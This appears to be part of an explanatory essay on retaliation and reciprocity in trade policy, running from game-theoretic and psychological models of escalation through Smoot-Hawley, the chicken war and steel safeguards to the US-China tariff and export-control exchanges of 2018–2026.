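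Participants could have exploited this leniency by defecting in the first round and then playing a lenient strategy, but hardly anyone tried it. The best cooperative strategy would have earned 0.2 per cent less than the best strategy of this kind when cooperation gave 8 points, and 5.3 per cent less when it gave 4. The students took an average of 1.3 seconds per move, and a government with a staff of analysts might be more likely to notice the opportunity.

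FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat the experiment, a successful one by Camerer and colleagues in 2016. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, likewise found that errors reduced people's cooperation with a partner who played strict tit-for-tat, and they too credit generosity as the remedy. But the participants were students playing for small sums, and none of them had to defend a lenient response to voters. The games in Fudenberg's experiment also lasted only about eight rounds.

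### When answers differ in size

Governments can also choose how many permits to cut. Suppose Westland responds to each of Eastland's cuts by cutting *a* times as many permits, and Eastland responds to each of Westland's by cutting *b* times as many. Each of Eastland's cuts is then *ab* times as large as its previous one. The exchange dies down if *ab* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

If a = 1.2 and b = 0.5, then ab is 0.6. Eastland cuts 100 permits, Westland cuts 120, Eastland cuts 60 more, Westland cuts 72 more, and so on. Each of Westland's cuts is larger than the Eastland cut it answers, but the cuts still shrink toward zero. In total, Eastland withdraws 250 permits and Westland 300. Those permits stay withdrawn after the exchange dies down unless somebody restores them.

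If b is 0.9 instead, ab is 1.08, and the cuts are 100, 120, 108, 130, 117, 140 and so on. By its seventh answer, Westland has no permits left to withdraw. The exchange grows because Eastland's restraint is too slight to offset Westland's overshooting. This is not escalation in the strict sense, since Eastland always answers with less than it received.

Both sides may believe they are matching exactly. In the earlier example, a permit earned a Westland haulier 20,000 euros a year and an Eastland haulier 10,000. If Westland matches by value, it answers a cut of 100 permits by cutting 200. If Eastland matches by number, it then cuts 200 of its own, and Westland responds by cutting 400. Here ab is 2, although each government follows a reasonable rule of equivalence. Eastland then cuts 400, and Westland would have to cut 800 to match, but it has only 400 permits left to cut.

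Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, built a similar model of arms races between the world wars. Let x be Westland's stock of arms and y Eastland's. Richardson's equations give the rate at which each changes:

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, and α and β measure how strongly the cost of its own existing arms restrains it. The constants g and h stand for grievances, which would lead a country to arm even if its rival had no arms (this g is unrelated to the forgiveness rate).

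The arms race settles at a stable level if αβ > kl, that is, if cost restrains the two states more strongly than they react to each other. Dividing by αβ gives (k/α)(l/β) < 1. The ratio k/α is the number of weapons Westland would eventually add for each extra one that Eastland kept, so it corresponds to a, and l/β corresponds to b.

For example, let k and l be 0.2, α and β 0.4, and both grievances 2. Each country then settles at 10 units of arms, where each year its reaction to the rival adds 2 units, its grievance adds 2 and cost removes 4. Halving both grievances would halve the arms. If k and l rise to 0.5, however, both stocks grow without limit.

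An unstable pair of countries can also disarm together. Suppose goodwill replaces the grievances, so that g and h are both −2, while k and l stay at 0.5. If each country starts with 25 units, both arm without limit, but if each starts with 15, both stocks shrink to nothing. A one-off reduction could therefore reverse this race, whereas a stable pair would drift back to its old levels.

Richardson fitted his equations to the spending of the two European alliances between 1909 and 1913 and found a close match, but that period gives only four year-to-year changes. He also thought the equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. A government that sees where an exchange is heading can change its a or b.

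### Overshooting while trying to match

People can answer with more than they received even when they are trying to match it. In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), Shergill, Bays and colleagues had six pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's fingers through a device that measured the force. Each person was told to press exactly as hard as the other just had, and neither knew what the other had been told. The first push was 0.25 newtons, roughly the weight of two tablespoons of sugar. Over eight turns the force rose by an average of 3.2 newtons, or 38 per cent a turn. In the terms used above, a and b were both about 1.38, so ab was about 1.9.

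Twelve more people then tried to match a force on their own finger. They pushed too hard when they pressed directly with the other hand, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick that controlled a motor. Shergill and colleagues concluded that the brain predicts the sensations a person's own movements will cause and weakens them, so a self-made push feels about half as strong as an identical push from outside.

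This mechanism cannot explain a trade war, because a government acts through officials and decrees, which resemble the joystick more than the finger. But the experiment shows how fast an exchange can grow when neither side intends it, and suggests how much one side would have to hold back. If Westland knew that both sides overshot by 38 per cent, it would have to aim at no more than about 52 per cent of each measure to keep ab at or below 1.

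Evidence closer to politics comes from *Reciprocity Is Not Give and Take*, by the psychologist Boaz Keysar and colleagues (2008), which reports five experiments with a dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money. Some dictators gave a partner part of their own 100 dollars, while others took part of the partner's 100 dollars. When the roles were reversed, people repaid giving in like measure but responded more selfishly to taking, even if both had left them with the same amount. Taking also tended to escalate. Keysar told Scientific American that people judged someone who gave them 50 dollars more generous than someone who took only 30, although the second had left them with 70.

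If governments react in the same way, Westland would resent Eastland more for cutting its permits from 1,000 to 500 than for raising them from 0 to 500, even though both moves lead to the same number of lorries on the road. Westland would then be inclined to respond with a cut of more than 500, while Eastland might think it had been moderate because it still issues 500 permits.

*Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* reports two other studies, which found consistent evidence that people reward kindness but no consistent evidence that they punish unkindness. Overshooting thus depends on the setting, and none of these experiments measures a or b for a government.

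### Greed and fear

Restraint makes sense if the rival is overshooting or has made a mistake, but if the rival is testing how much it can take, restraint invites more. Westland therefore needs to know why Eastland restricted its permits as well as what Eastland did. The economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky cover uncertainty about a rival's past actions and about its preferences and intentions in a survey of research on conflict under imperfect information.

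Jervis contrasted two accounts of rivalry in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the *deterrence model*, the rival wants to expand and probes for weakness. Concessions bring conflict closer because they lead the rival to expect more, whereas a firm answer prevents it. The standard example is the appeasement of Germany in the 1930s. In the *spiral model*, both sides mainly want security, but each side's efforts to protect itself frighten the other. A firm answer then confirms the rival's fears and leads to another restriction. People who favour this model often cite the years before the First World War, though historians still disagree about how much of the war was due to fear rather than German ambition.

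The lorry example can show why the same response has opposite effects. Suppose Eastland makes a small cut and Westland responds with a large one, which makes Eastland think Westland is more willing to impose restrictions.

A greedy Eastland has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma used so far. At a discount factor of 0.9, it refrains from a one-year cut only if it thinks Westland is at least 74 per cent likely to retaliate. A firm response from Westland deters the next cut if it raises Eastland's estimate of that likelihood from 60 to 80 per cent.

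A frightened Eastland is in a stag hunt. Suppose it gets 4 points if both countries stay open, 3 if it restricts alone, 1 if both restrict, and 0 if it stays open alone. It then prefers to stay open if it thinks Westland is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If the firm answer lowers that estimate from 60 to 40 per cent, Eastland restricts its permits in self-defence.

Westland then has to act on a guess. Say that peace is worth 3 points a year to Westland and a standoff is worth 1. A firm answer brings peace if Eastland is greedy, but a standoff if it is frightened. A soft answer brings peace if Eastland is frightened, but a greedy Eastland responds by cutting every other year, which leaves Westland with 1.5 points a year. Firmness is better only if Westland thinks there is at least a 57 per cent chance that Eastland is greedy. The threshold depends on these invented payoffs, and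 a government with more to lose from exploitation would choose firmness at a lower probability.

Eastland's reaction may not show whether it is frightened or greedy. A frightened state may answer firmness with another cut, but so may a greedy one that is not yet convinced that Westland will hold out. Jervis argued that governments tend to misread such reactions because they assume their own peaceful intentions are obvious. If Westland believes that Eastland knows it has nothing to fear, it will take any restriction by Eastland as proof of aggression. Eastland may be making the same mistake about Westland.

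One partial solution is to attach an offer to the firm answer. Westland can restrict 500 permits and promise to restore them as soon as Eastland restores its own. A greedy Eastland then learns that it loses by cutting permits, and a frightened one has a way to return to openness if it believes the promise. A government that announces permanent restrictions gives a frightened rival no such way back.

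Westland may also be able to protect itself without hurting Eastland. In his 1978 article, Jervis argued that fear does less damage when states can distinguish defensive measures from offensive ones, and when defence is easier than attack. Westland could, for example, pay to move its freight by rail. This would reduce the harm from Eastland's next cut without taking permits from Eastland's hauliers. If Westland can protect itself only by restricting Eastland in return, Eastland can't tell whether Westland is acting out of fear or greed.

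## Have matching tariffs opened markets or closed them?

Economists can test these arguments fairly directly with tariffs, because governments publish their duties and economists can measure how trade changed afterwards. The best-known exchange of tariffs began in the United States in 1930, and within a few years it had led to both a round of retaliation and a new way of lowering tariffs by agreement.

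### Retaliation against the Smoot-Hawley tariff

In June 1930 President Herbert Hoover signed the Smoot-Hawley tariff. Republicans had promised higher duties to help struggling farmers, but Congress raised duties on manufactured goods too. The average duty on taxed imports rose from about 40 to 47 per cent, according to *From Smoot-Hawley to Reciprocal Trade Agreements* (Irwin, 1998).

By the autumn of 1929, 35 countries and colonies had sent Washington official protests against the bill. But Congress treated tariffs as a domestic matter, and exporters, who had the most to fear from retaliation, had less influence than the industries that wanted protection.

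Several countries then retaliated. Canada imposed duties on 16 American products that made up nearly a third of US exports to Canada. Italy at least doubled its duties on cars, and Spain raised its duties on cars, sewing machines and razor blades, most of which came from the United States. Many governments had promised the United States most-favoured-nation treatment, so they could not openly single out American goods. They could, however, choose products that mainly Americans sold. Czechoslovakia let each country with most-favoured-nation status send it up to 750 cars, which held back American exporters but not French ones.

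*The Smoot-Hawley Trade War* (Mitchener, Wandschneider and O'Rourke, 2021) used quarterly trade figures for 99 economies to estimate how much retaliation reduced US exports. Because most countries were buying less from everyone during the Depression, the study compared each country's imports from the United States with its imports from elsewhere, and allowed for the general fall in American exports. On this measure, US exports to retaliating countries fell by 28 to 33 per cent, revised to 28 to 32 per cent in the version published in 2022. Exports to countries that had protested but not openly retaliated fell by 15 to 22 per cent, possibly because of quotas and boycotts.

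The retaliation hit the largest American exports hardest. In retaliating countries, the top ten fell by 33 per cent more than other American goods, and cars fell even further. Cars were an easy target because buyers knew the brands and local factories did not need them as an input.

Retaliation also hurt the countries that imposed it. Mitchener and colleagues calculate that by 1931 these countries' welfare had fallen by about 0.6 per cent, a loss equal to 17 per cent of their gains from trade in 1929. Other shocks, including the American tariff itself, may account for part of that loss.

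Historians disagree about how much of the foreign response was retaliation. Irwin accepts that Canada, Spain and Switzerland retaliated, but thinks most countries raised tariffs for domestic reasons and would probably have done so anyway, though he calls this reading somewhat impressionistic. His account is compatible with that of Mitchener and colleagues, whose method filters out tariffs that hit every supplier equally. Domestic politics could explain most of the new tariffs, while retaliation explains the extra losses of American exporters. Neither kind of tariff was the main reason for the collapse in trade. The volume of American imports fell by about 40 per cent in two years, mostly because incomes fell.

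Retaliation did not make the United States repeal the tariff. In 1932 Hoover vetoed a bill that would have authorized tariff negotiations, calling the tariff "solely a domestic question".

### How the 1934 act turned reciprocity around

The Democrats had cut tariffs unilaterally in 1913, but after winning the presidency and Congress in 1932 they chose to bargain with other countries instead. High unemployment made unilateral cuts politically impossible, and repealing Smoot-Hawley would not have removed the foreign barriers that had gone up since. The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934 let the president change duties by up to 50 per cent in agreements with other countries, without asking Congress to approve each agreement. This authority lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it.

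The word "reciprocity" had appeared in American law before, usually for threats. From 1890 the president could put penalty duties on sugar, coffee and hides from countries whose tariffs on American goods he considered unreasonable. In 1897 Congress tried offering concessions, and apparently set duties 20 per cent higher than it otherwise would have so that negotiators could bargain them down. Negotiators reached eleven agreements, but Congress never voted on any of them, and the inflated duties stayed. Foreign governments had learned that an American president could not deliver what he offered, an obstacle that the 1934 act removed.

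When the president cut a duty in one agreement, the cut also applied to every other country with most-favoured-nation status, so those countries had a reason to wait and offer nothing in return. To limit this, American negotiators offered a cut on a product only to its principal supplier. By 1940 the United States had agreements with 21 countries, which accounted for over 60 per cent of its trade. Seven of the eleven countries that Mitchener and colleagues count as retaliators had signed agreements by 1943, beginning with Cuba and including Canada and France.

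The agreements lowered American tariffs only modestly at first. Irwin estimates that by 1939 they had cut the average duty by about 13 per cent, which undid roughly half of the Smoot-Hawley increase. The average duty fell from 59 per cent in 1932 to 12 per cent in 1954, but negotiated cuts explain only 29 per cent of that fall. Inflation caused most of the rest, because Congress had set many duties as fixed dollar amounts. A 2-dollar duty on a 4-dollar item is 50 per cent of the price, but it falls to 25 per cent if the price doubles.

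The Senate Finance Committee's *Extending the Authority of the President Under Section 350* (1940) credited the agreements with helping exports. Exports to the countries that signed had risen by 62.8 per cent, but those may have been the countries whose trade was recovering anyway.

Retaliation seems to have changed few minds in Congress. Of the 178 House members who voted on both laws, only six supported Smoot-Hawley and then the 1934 act. Policy changed because Democrats replaced Republicans, and Irwin finds that the tariff had little to do with their victories. But foreign barriers did affect how the Democrats cut tariffs, by giving them a reason to trade cuts for access to markets abroad. This made the cuts harder to reverse, since a later Congress that raised a duty would risk losing the foreign concession. In 1947, 23 countries used much the same procedure to negotiate the General Agreement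 on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the WTO.

### The chicken war

In 1962 the European Economic Community, the six-country forerunner of the European Union (EU), raised its duties on imported chicken, and by 1963 they were almost three times the old rate, at 12.3 cents a pound. American poultry had been selling well in West Germany, and Arkansas producers lobbied hard for a response. According to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas entry *Chicken War*, their senator, J. William Fulbright, warned that the dispute could lead the United States to withdraw some of its troops from West Germany.

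According to TIME's *Common Market Chicken Armistice*, the United States put its loss at 46 million dollars a year, while the Europeans put it at 19 million. If the United States had retaliated against 46 million dollars' worth of trade, the Europeans would have seen the retaliation as 2.4 times as large as the loss. As with the permits counted by number and by value, such a gap can make an exchange of restrictions escalate.

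The two sides instead asked a GATT panel from uninvolved countries to value the lost trade. Its opinion was not binding, but the United States reduced its planned retaliation from $46 million to $26 million. The State Department's *Circular Telegram 1053 to Bonn, December 11* shows that American officials still preferred to avoid retaliating and would have considered any significant cut in the poultry levies.

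No such offer came in time. In December 1963 President Johnson (1963), in *Proclamation Increasing Rates of Duty on Specified Articles*, raised duties on potato starch, dextrine and expensive brandy, and raised the duty on trucks worth 1,000 dollars or more to 25 per cent. GATT rules required him to apply the duties to all countries, so they also affected truck makers in countries that had never restricted American chicken.

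The trade war that many had feared did not follow, and Walker (2017), in *Dispute Settlement*, credits the GATT procedure. But the duties did not win back the German market for American chicken. Johnson had set no end date, and the United States lifted the duties on brandy and starch only over the following decades. The truck duty was still in force forty years later, when Ikenson (2003) wrote that "nobody quite knows why". By then it had lost any practical connection with chicken and served only to protect American truck makers, so it was no longer a reciprocal restriction.

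### Why an equal answer can remove the gain from a tariff

The United States was using a right in Article XXVIII of the GATT. A government may take back a tariff concession, but if it cannot agree on compensation with the countries affected, those countries may withdraw "substantially equivalent concessions" of their own. Article 22.4 of the WTO's dispute rules sets the same limit on retaliation when a government breaks the rules and does not comply with a ruling. The retaliation can target different goods, so a country that loses steel exports may raise tariffs on oranges, as long as the trade effects are equal.

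Economists Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger have explained why governments might want this limit. A country that imports a lot can use a tariff to improve its *terms of trade*, the price of its exports relative to its imports, because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep its business.

Suppose Westland imports 10 million kilos of Eastland's cheese a year at 10 euros a kilo, then imposes a duty of 2 euros a kilo. Eastland's dairies cut their price to 9 euros, Westland's shoppers pay 11, and trade falls to 8 million kilos. Westland's treasury collects 16 million euros, half of it in effect from Eastland's dairies. Westland's shoppers lose about 9 million: 8 million in duty and 1 million in the benefit they lose by buying less cheese. Westland therefore gains 7 million overall, while Eastland loses 9 million.

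Suppose Eastland puts an equivalent duty on timber from Westland, with the same effects in reverse. Westland loses 9 million on timber, and both countries end up 2 million worse off than before either duty. The pre-duty prices of cheese and timber have both fallen by a tenth, so each country's exports still buy as much of the other's as before. Westland has lost the gain it made at Eastland's expense and is left with less trade.

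Bagwell and Staiger (2009), in *The WTO*, derive the general result in a few lines. Let p be the world price of a country's imports in units of its exports, M the quantity it imports and E the quantity it exports. If trade balances, then pM = E both before and after the tariffs change. Reciprocity requires imports and exports to change by the same value at the old price:

p₀(M₁ − M₀) = E₁ − E₀

Replacing E₁ with p₁M₁ and E₀ with p₀M₀ gives

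(p₁ − p₀)M₁ = 0

As long as the country still imports something, tariff changes that satisfy reciprocity leave the terms of trade unchanged (p₁ = p₀).

A government may still raise a tariff for domestic political reasons. Westland's ministers may want higher cheese prices because dairy farmers vote for them, and may accept higher timber prices abroad in return. Bagwell and Staiger allow for any such political aim. In their model, equivalence removes only the temptation to make foreigners pay. Tariffs are then stable if each government already has the domestic prices it wants, given fixed terms of trade.

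The same rule explains why governments can gain by cutting tariffs together. If Westland cuts its duty alone, Eastland's dairies can charge more. If Eastland cuts its timber duty to match, both countries trade more and neither has to accept worse terms. Actual negotiations seem to have worked this way. In the Uruguay Round, the talks that created the WTO in 1995, the United States made larger cuts on products exported by countries that had opened their own markets. A study of EU tariffs found a similar pattern.

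Equal effects on trade do not require equal tariffs. Bown, Caliendo and colleagues (2025), in *Reciprocity and the Labor Market Effects of Trade Liberalization*, show that a larger or less open country needs a smaller tariff change to reciprocate a given cut. They contrast this with President Donald Trump's "reciprocal tariffs", which match tariff levels product by product and country by country and can have far from equal effects on trade. The United States has accused China of failing to reciprocate after joining the WTO in 2001, but Bown and colleagues calculate that China cut its tariffs by more than reciprocity with the Uruguay Round required.

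In its simplest form, the argument assumes balanced trade. It also doesn't apply to a country too small to affect world prices, because retaliating cannot restore that country's terms of trade and mainly makes its imports more expensive. In *An Economic Theory of GATT* (Bagwell and Staiger, 1997), reciprocity produces efficient agreements only if governments also treat all trading partners alike. Retaliation in a WTO dispute targets one country, so it doesn't meet that condition.

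### The steel safeguards

In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed three-year duties of up to 30 per cent on many kinds of imported steel. He relied on a *safeguard*, an exception that lets a government temporarily restrict imports when a surge in them harms a domestic industry. The exception dates back to 1947, when senior Republican senators let the GATT negotiations proceed in return for an escape clause. Over the next four years, American industries applied 21 times and obtained only two tariff increases, one on women's fur felt hats and one on the fur that hatters used.

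The EU and seven other WTO members challenged the steel duties. In November 2003 the Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, agreed that the duties broke WTO rules. The EU had already listed about $2.2 billion worth of American goods for retaliatory duties, including citrus fruit from Florida, a closely divided state in presidential elections. On 4 December, days before the European duties were due to begin, Bush lifted the steel duties.

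The timing suggests that the threat mattered, but it was not the only pressure. American manufacturers that bought steel had complained about higher costs, and Bush said that the duties had achieved their purpose. The threat also did not work quickly. The steel industry had about 20 months of protection, and the United States faced no penalty for that period because WTO members may retaliate only against a breach that continues. A government that needs protection for only a year or two can therefore break the rules, lose the case and withdraw the duties before retaliation begins.

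A government that loses before a panel can now stall that procedure by appealing. The United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, and the WTO cannot authorize retaliation while the appeal is undecided. Some members, including the EU, agreed on a substitute appeal procedure in 2020, but it binds only those that joined.

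An injured government now has two poor options in many disputes. If it waits for authorization, the other side keeps the gain that equivalent retaliation was supposed to remove. If it retaliates without authorization, it has to estimate its own injury, as the United States and the Europeans did when they arrived at 46 and 19 million dollars. The EU changed its law in 2021 so that it could retaliate without authorization when an appeal blocks a case.

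The missing court is only part of the explanation, however. The Appellate Body could still hear appeals in June 2018, when American steel duties reached the EU and Canada, but both retaliated within about a month without waiting for a ruling. The United States and China also began imposing tariffs on each other that year without waiting for one.

### Does the power to retaliate deter?

Authorized retaliation is rare. Governments used the GATT procedure for it only once in almost 50 years, and WTO members have used the WTO procedure in only a few disputes. That could mean that retaliation is unimportant, or that the threat of it is usually enough. Bagwell and Staiger cite evidence that the threat often prompts a settlement early in a dispute, which supports the second explanation.

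Dluhosch and Horgos (2013) compared countries and found that those more often involved in WTO disputes with tit-for-tat strategies have more liberal trade policies on average. The direction of causation is uncertain, since countries that trade more have more to dispute, and rich, open economies can more easily pay for lawyers.

Anti-dumping duties, which governments impose on imports they consider unfairly cheap, provide more direct evidence. In *Antidumping and Retaliation Threats* (2003), Bruce Blonigen and Chad Bown studied American cases from 1980 to 1998 and found that American industries were less likely to seek duties against countries that could respond with anti-dumping duties of their own. The study compares many decisions within one country, so differences between open and closed economies cannot explain the result. But it covers only duties on single products, and a government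 facing a national campaign for protection may be harder to deter.

A common objection to retaliation is that it helps industries that wanted protection all along. They can present their request as an answer to foreign unfairness, and a minister who might have refused truck makers a plain subsidy can justify a truck duty as retaliation. If lobbies in both countries do this, each new duty gives the other country's lobby an excuse to ask for another. The two governments may then be in the deadlock described earlier, where neither wants the restrictions to end.

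Dluhosch (2016), in *Tit-for-tat in trade policies*, tested this objection in an evolutionary model in which special interests have varying influence over a government's strategy. She found that the range of conditions that produce a prisoner's dilemma narrowed, even when powerful groups had a stake in protection. So lobbying does not necessarily turn tit-for-tat into a trade war. But the result depends on a model, and it does not rule out cases like the truck duty, where one industry keeps its protection after the dispute has ended.

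Retaliation also creates lobbies against protection. Florida's citrus growers had no reason to care about steel duties until the EU put oranges on its retaliation list. The economist DeRemer bases a theory of trade agreements on this kind of pressure rather than on the terms of trade. In his model, governments negotiate lower tariffs because exporters are politically powerful, and they can cut tariffs so far that domestic firms lose more than consumers gain. Governments then have a reason to help those firms in less visible ways, and this disguised protection may partly close the markets that reciprocity opened.

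### Which duties ended

The steel duties ended quickly because the president could lift them alone and knew what retaliation he would avoid. The EU had published its list of retaliatory duties, with their size and starting date. In 1930 the threats were vaguer and were aimed at a Congress in which hundreds of members had traded votes on individual duties. Nobody in Congress could offer Canada a lower duty in exchange for not retaliating. The 1934 act gave the president that power, but only after a change of government.

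It also mattered whether anyone had begun to benefit from the retaliation. The European duties on oranges never took effect, so no European grower came to depend on them. But American truck makers had a protected market from January 1964, and a settlement over poultry offered them nothing in return for giving it up. The GATT panel had kept the American retaliation to an agreed size, which probably helped to prevent escalation, but the procedure did not require the retaliation to end.

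These cases probably understate how effective the power to retaliate is. When a threat works, as it may have with steel, the retaliatory duties never come into force. Governments mostly impose these duties in disputes where the threat has already failed, so it is not surprising that many of them last.

Governments can still limit how long such a duty will last when they impose it. The president's power to negotiate tariffs under the 1934 act expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. If Johnson had put a similar limit on his proclamation, truck makers would have had to ask for protection again in 1967 and justify it on grounds other than the chicken dispute.

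## What came of the exchange of tariffs and export controls between the United States and China?

The chicken and steel disputes each involved a few products, and international rules capped the retaliation. Since 2018 the United States and China have exchanged restrictions on most of their trade, and each government has decided for itself how much to retaliate. In April 2025 their duties rose high enough to stop much of that trade. Six months later they agreed on a truce, which both have since extended to 10 January 2027.

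### From taxing goods to withholding them

| Date | Move | Answer | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Aug 2018 | US duty of 25% | Chinese duty of 25%, on the same days | $50 billion of goods each |
| Sep 2018 | US duty of 10% on more goods | Chinese duty of 5–10% | $200 billion against $60 billion |
| May–Jun 2019 | US raises that duty to 25% | China raises its own to as much as 25% | Largely the same goods |
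| Sep 2019 | US duty of 15% on more goods | Chinese duty of 5–10% | About $110 billion against part of a $75 billion list |
| Oct 2022 | US licences for advanced chips and chipmaking tools | Licences for gallium and germanium (Aug 2023) | US rule aimed at China; Chinese rule covers all buyers |
| Oct 2023 | US widens the chip controls | Licences for more graphite, announced three days later | All buyers |
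| Dec 2024 | US widens them again | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | US buyers only |
| Feb–Mar 2025 | US duty of 20%, in two steps | Chinese duties of 10–15% | All Chinese goods against selected US goods |
| Apr 2025 | US adds 34%, raised to 84% and then 125% | The same three rates, plus licences for seven rare earths | US total of 145% |
| May 2025 | Geneva: US cuts the April duty to 10% | China does the same | 90 days at first |
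| Sep 2025 | US affiliates rule | Rare-earth rules reaching foreign producers (Oct) | Majority-owned firms against users of Chinese materials |
| 30 Oct 2025 | Busan: US suspends the affiliates rule and trims tariffs | China suspends its October rules | One year |

China matched the first American duties dollar for dollar, but it could not keep this up because it bought much less from the United States than it sold there. In 2017 the United States imported about $505 billion worth of Chinese goods and sold China about $130 billion worth. By the end of September 2018, American duties covered half of the goods imported from China. China had already taxed $110 billion of its $130 billion in American imports and, like Westland with its permits, was running out of things to restrict.

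The "phase one" agreement of January 2020 halved the tariffs the United States had imposed the previous September and left the earlier ones in place. China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years but, by Chad Bown's count, bought none of the extra.

Each government then restricted goods that the other could not easily buy elsewhere. In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses sensitive exports, closed gaps in those controls with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). China produces most of the world's gallium and germanium, which chipmakers and arms makers need, and in August 2023 it began requiring export licences for both. Beijing cited national security and did not call this retaliation. The link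 to American controls was clearer in December 2024, when China banned sales of these metals to the United States a day after Washington announced another chip rule. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the ban was widely seen as retaliation.

In April 2025 the two sides returned to tariffs. China matched each American increase exactly, adding 34 percentage points, then 50, then 41. In the notation used for the lorry permits, China's *b* was 1. The American *a* was about 1.5 when the United States answered China's 34 points with 50, and about 0.8 when it answered 50 with 41. Exact matching did not stop the increases, because the United States treated each match as a new offence. They ended only when the duties were so high that another increase would have made little difference. On 11 April China announced that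 it would ignore any further rise, since American goods could no longer sell in China.

In Geneva in May, each side kept 10 percentage points of the duty it had imposed in April, suspended 24 and cancelled the rest. The United States soon complained that China was still holding up rare-earth licences, and it restricted sales of chip-design software and jet-engine parts. In London in June, the two sides agreed to ease both sets of restrictions.

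### How China copied the American rules

The United States can require an export licence even for a machine built in another country, if American parts or technology went into it. The Bureau of Industry and Security also lists companies that need a licence to receive certain goods. The affiliates rule, published on 30 September 2025, extended these controls to more buyers. According to Dechert (2026), in *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal*, the rule would automatically apply the same licence requirement to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties.

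China's rules of 9 October followed the same legal pattern. They added five rare earths to the seven that already needed an export licence and, according to The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026), required foreign producers who use Chinese materials to comply. A product made abroad could need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of its value. China also adopted its own 50 per cent ownership test.

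China's controls mirrored the American ones in form but were an escalation in the strict sense because their scope was wider, since rare-earth magnets go into cars, phones and weapons all over the world. Trump responded by threatening an additional 100 per cent tariff from 1 November. Three weeks after the Chinese announcement, he and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to the truce. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), the United States suspended the affiliates rule in exchange for China suspending its rare-earth limits.

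### What happened during the truce

| Date (2026) | Move | Answer | Size or term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan | US eases its review of some chip exports to China | None in kind | Case by case |
| Jun | US list of firms it says aid China's military | China bars dual-use exports to US firms and bans purchases from others | 80 firms against 10 and 46 |
| Sep | US agrees to extend the truce | China agrees too | To 10 Jan 2027 |
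| Nov 5–9 | US keeps the affiliates rule suspended | China keeps its 24% duty suspended | To 10 Jan 2027 |
| Nov 16 | US rule on renting advanced chips | China threatens countermeasures (Nov 17) | In force from Nov 19 |
| Nov 24 | China keeps its minerals ban suspended | None in kind | To 27 Jan 2027 |
| Nov 25 | US proposes a new tariff | China reserves the right to respond (Nov 26) | Up to 20% |

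American courts changed the exchange more than either government did. Trump had imposed the 2025 duties on China under an economic emergency law, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that this law did not authorise such tariffs. Almazora's *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners* (2026) counts the ruling as one of two court defeats for the tariff programme that year. Trump next used a law that allowed broad tariffs for only 150 days, according to News India Times' *Trump proposes new tariffs on China, Europe, India and other trade partners* (2026). He then turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act, which permits tariffs against unfair foreign practices after an investigation.

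The ruling removed the American duty that China had retaliated against in April 2025, but China kept its retaliatory duty. Yicai Global's *China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months* (2026) reports that the 10 per cent duty on American goods stayed in place in November, with the other 24 percentage points still suspended. Beijing had a reason to keep it, because Washington was already replacing the duties the court had struck down. In July the United States imposed duties on 60 countries, citing forced labour.

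In November the United States proposed a further tariff over excess manufacturing capacity. Sheppard's *Capacity For More Tariffs?* (2026) puts the rate for China at up to 20 per cent, which includes the July duty but would be added to the tariffs from 2018. The rate could rise to 40 per cent if talks fail, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). The American trade representative said the proposal fell within an existing understanding with Beijing, according to The New Indian Express' *China says reserves right to take 'measures' after new US tariffs*, but China's commerce ministry called the proposal a pretext for protectionism.

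Section 301 also slows escalation. In April 2025 the president raised the duty on China twice within two days. By contrast, the Section 301 investigation into excess capacity opened in March 2026, led to a proposal in November, and requires hearings in January 2027. This gives the other side months to negotiate before a duty takes effect.

No such delay applies to blacklists and export controls. In June the United States published a new list of companies that it accused of aiding China's military, including Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. China responded by banning exports of dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses, to ten American firms. AFP, the French news agency, reports that these included MP Materials, which mines rare earths. China also barred government bodies from buying products from 46 American firms. It is hard to compare the size of the two countries'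 measures. The American list mainly restricts business with the Defense Department, so a firm with no military customers may lose little by being on it. A magnet maker that cannot get Chinese materials may have to stop production.

The most serious test came on 16 November, with a new US rule on remote access to advanced chips. Existing controls restricted shipments of these chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent them in a data centre in Malaysia. Under the rule, exporters need a licence to supply any data centre, in any country, that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. The rule also requires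 licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

The two sides disagreed about who had moved first. The American agency said the rule closed a gap in controls that the truce had never covered. China's commerce ministry said the rule went against what the two leaders had agreed, and that China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. If China now retaliates, Washington will probably see that as the first offence and Beijing will probably see it as a response, the same disagreement Eastland and Westland had after the disputed count of permits.

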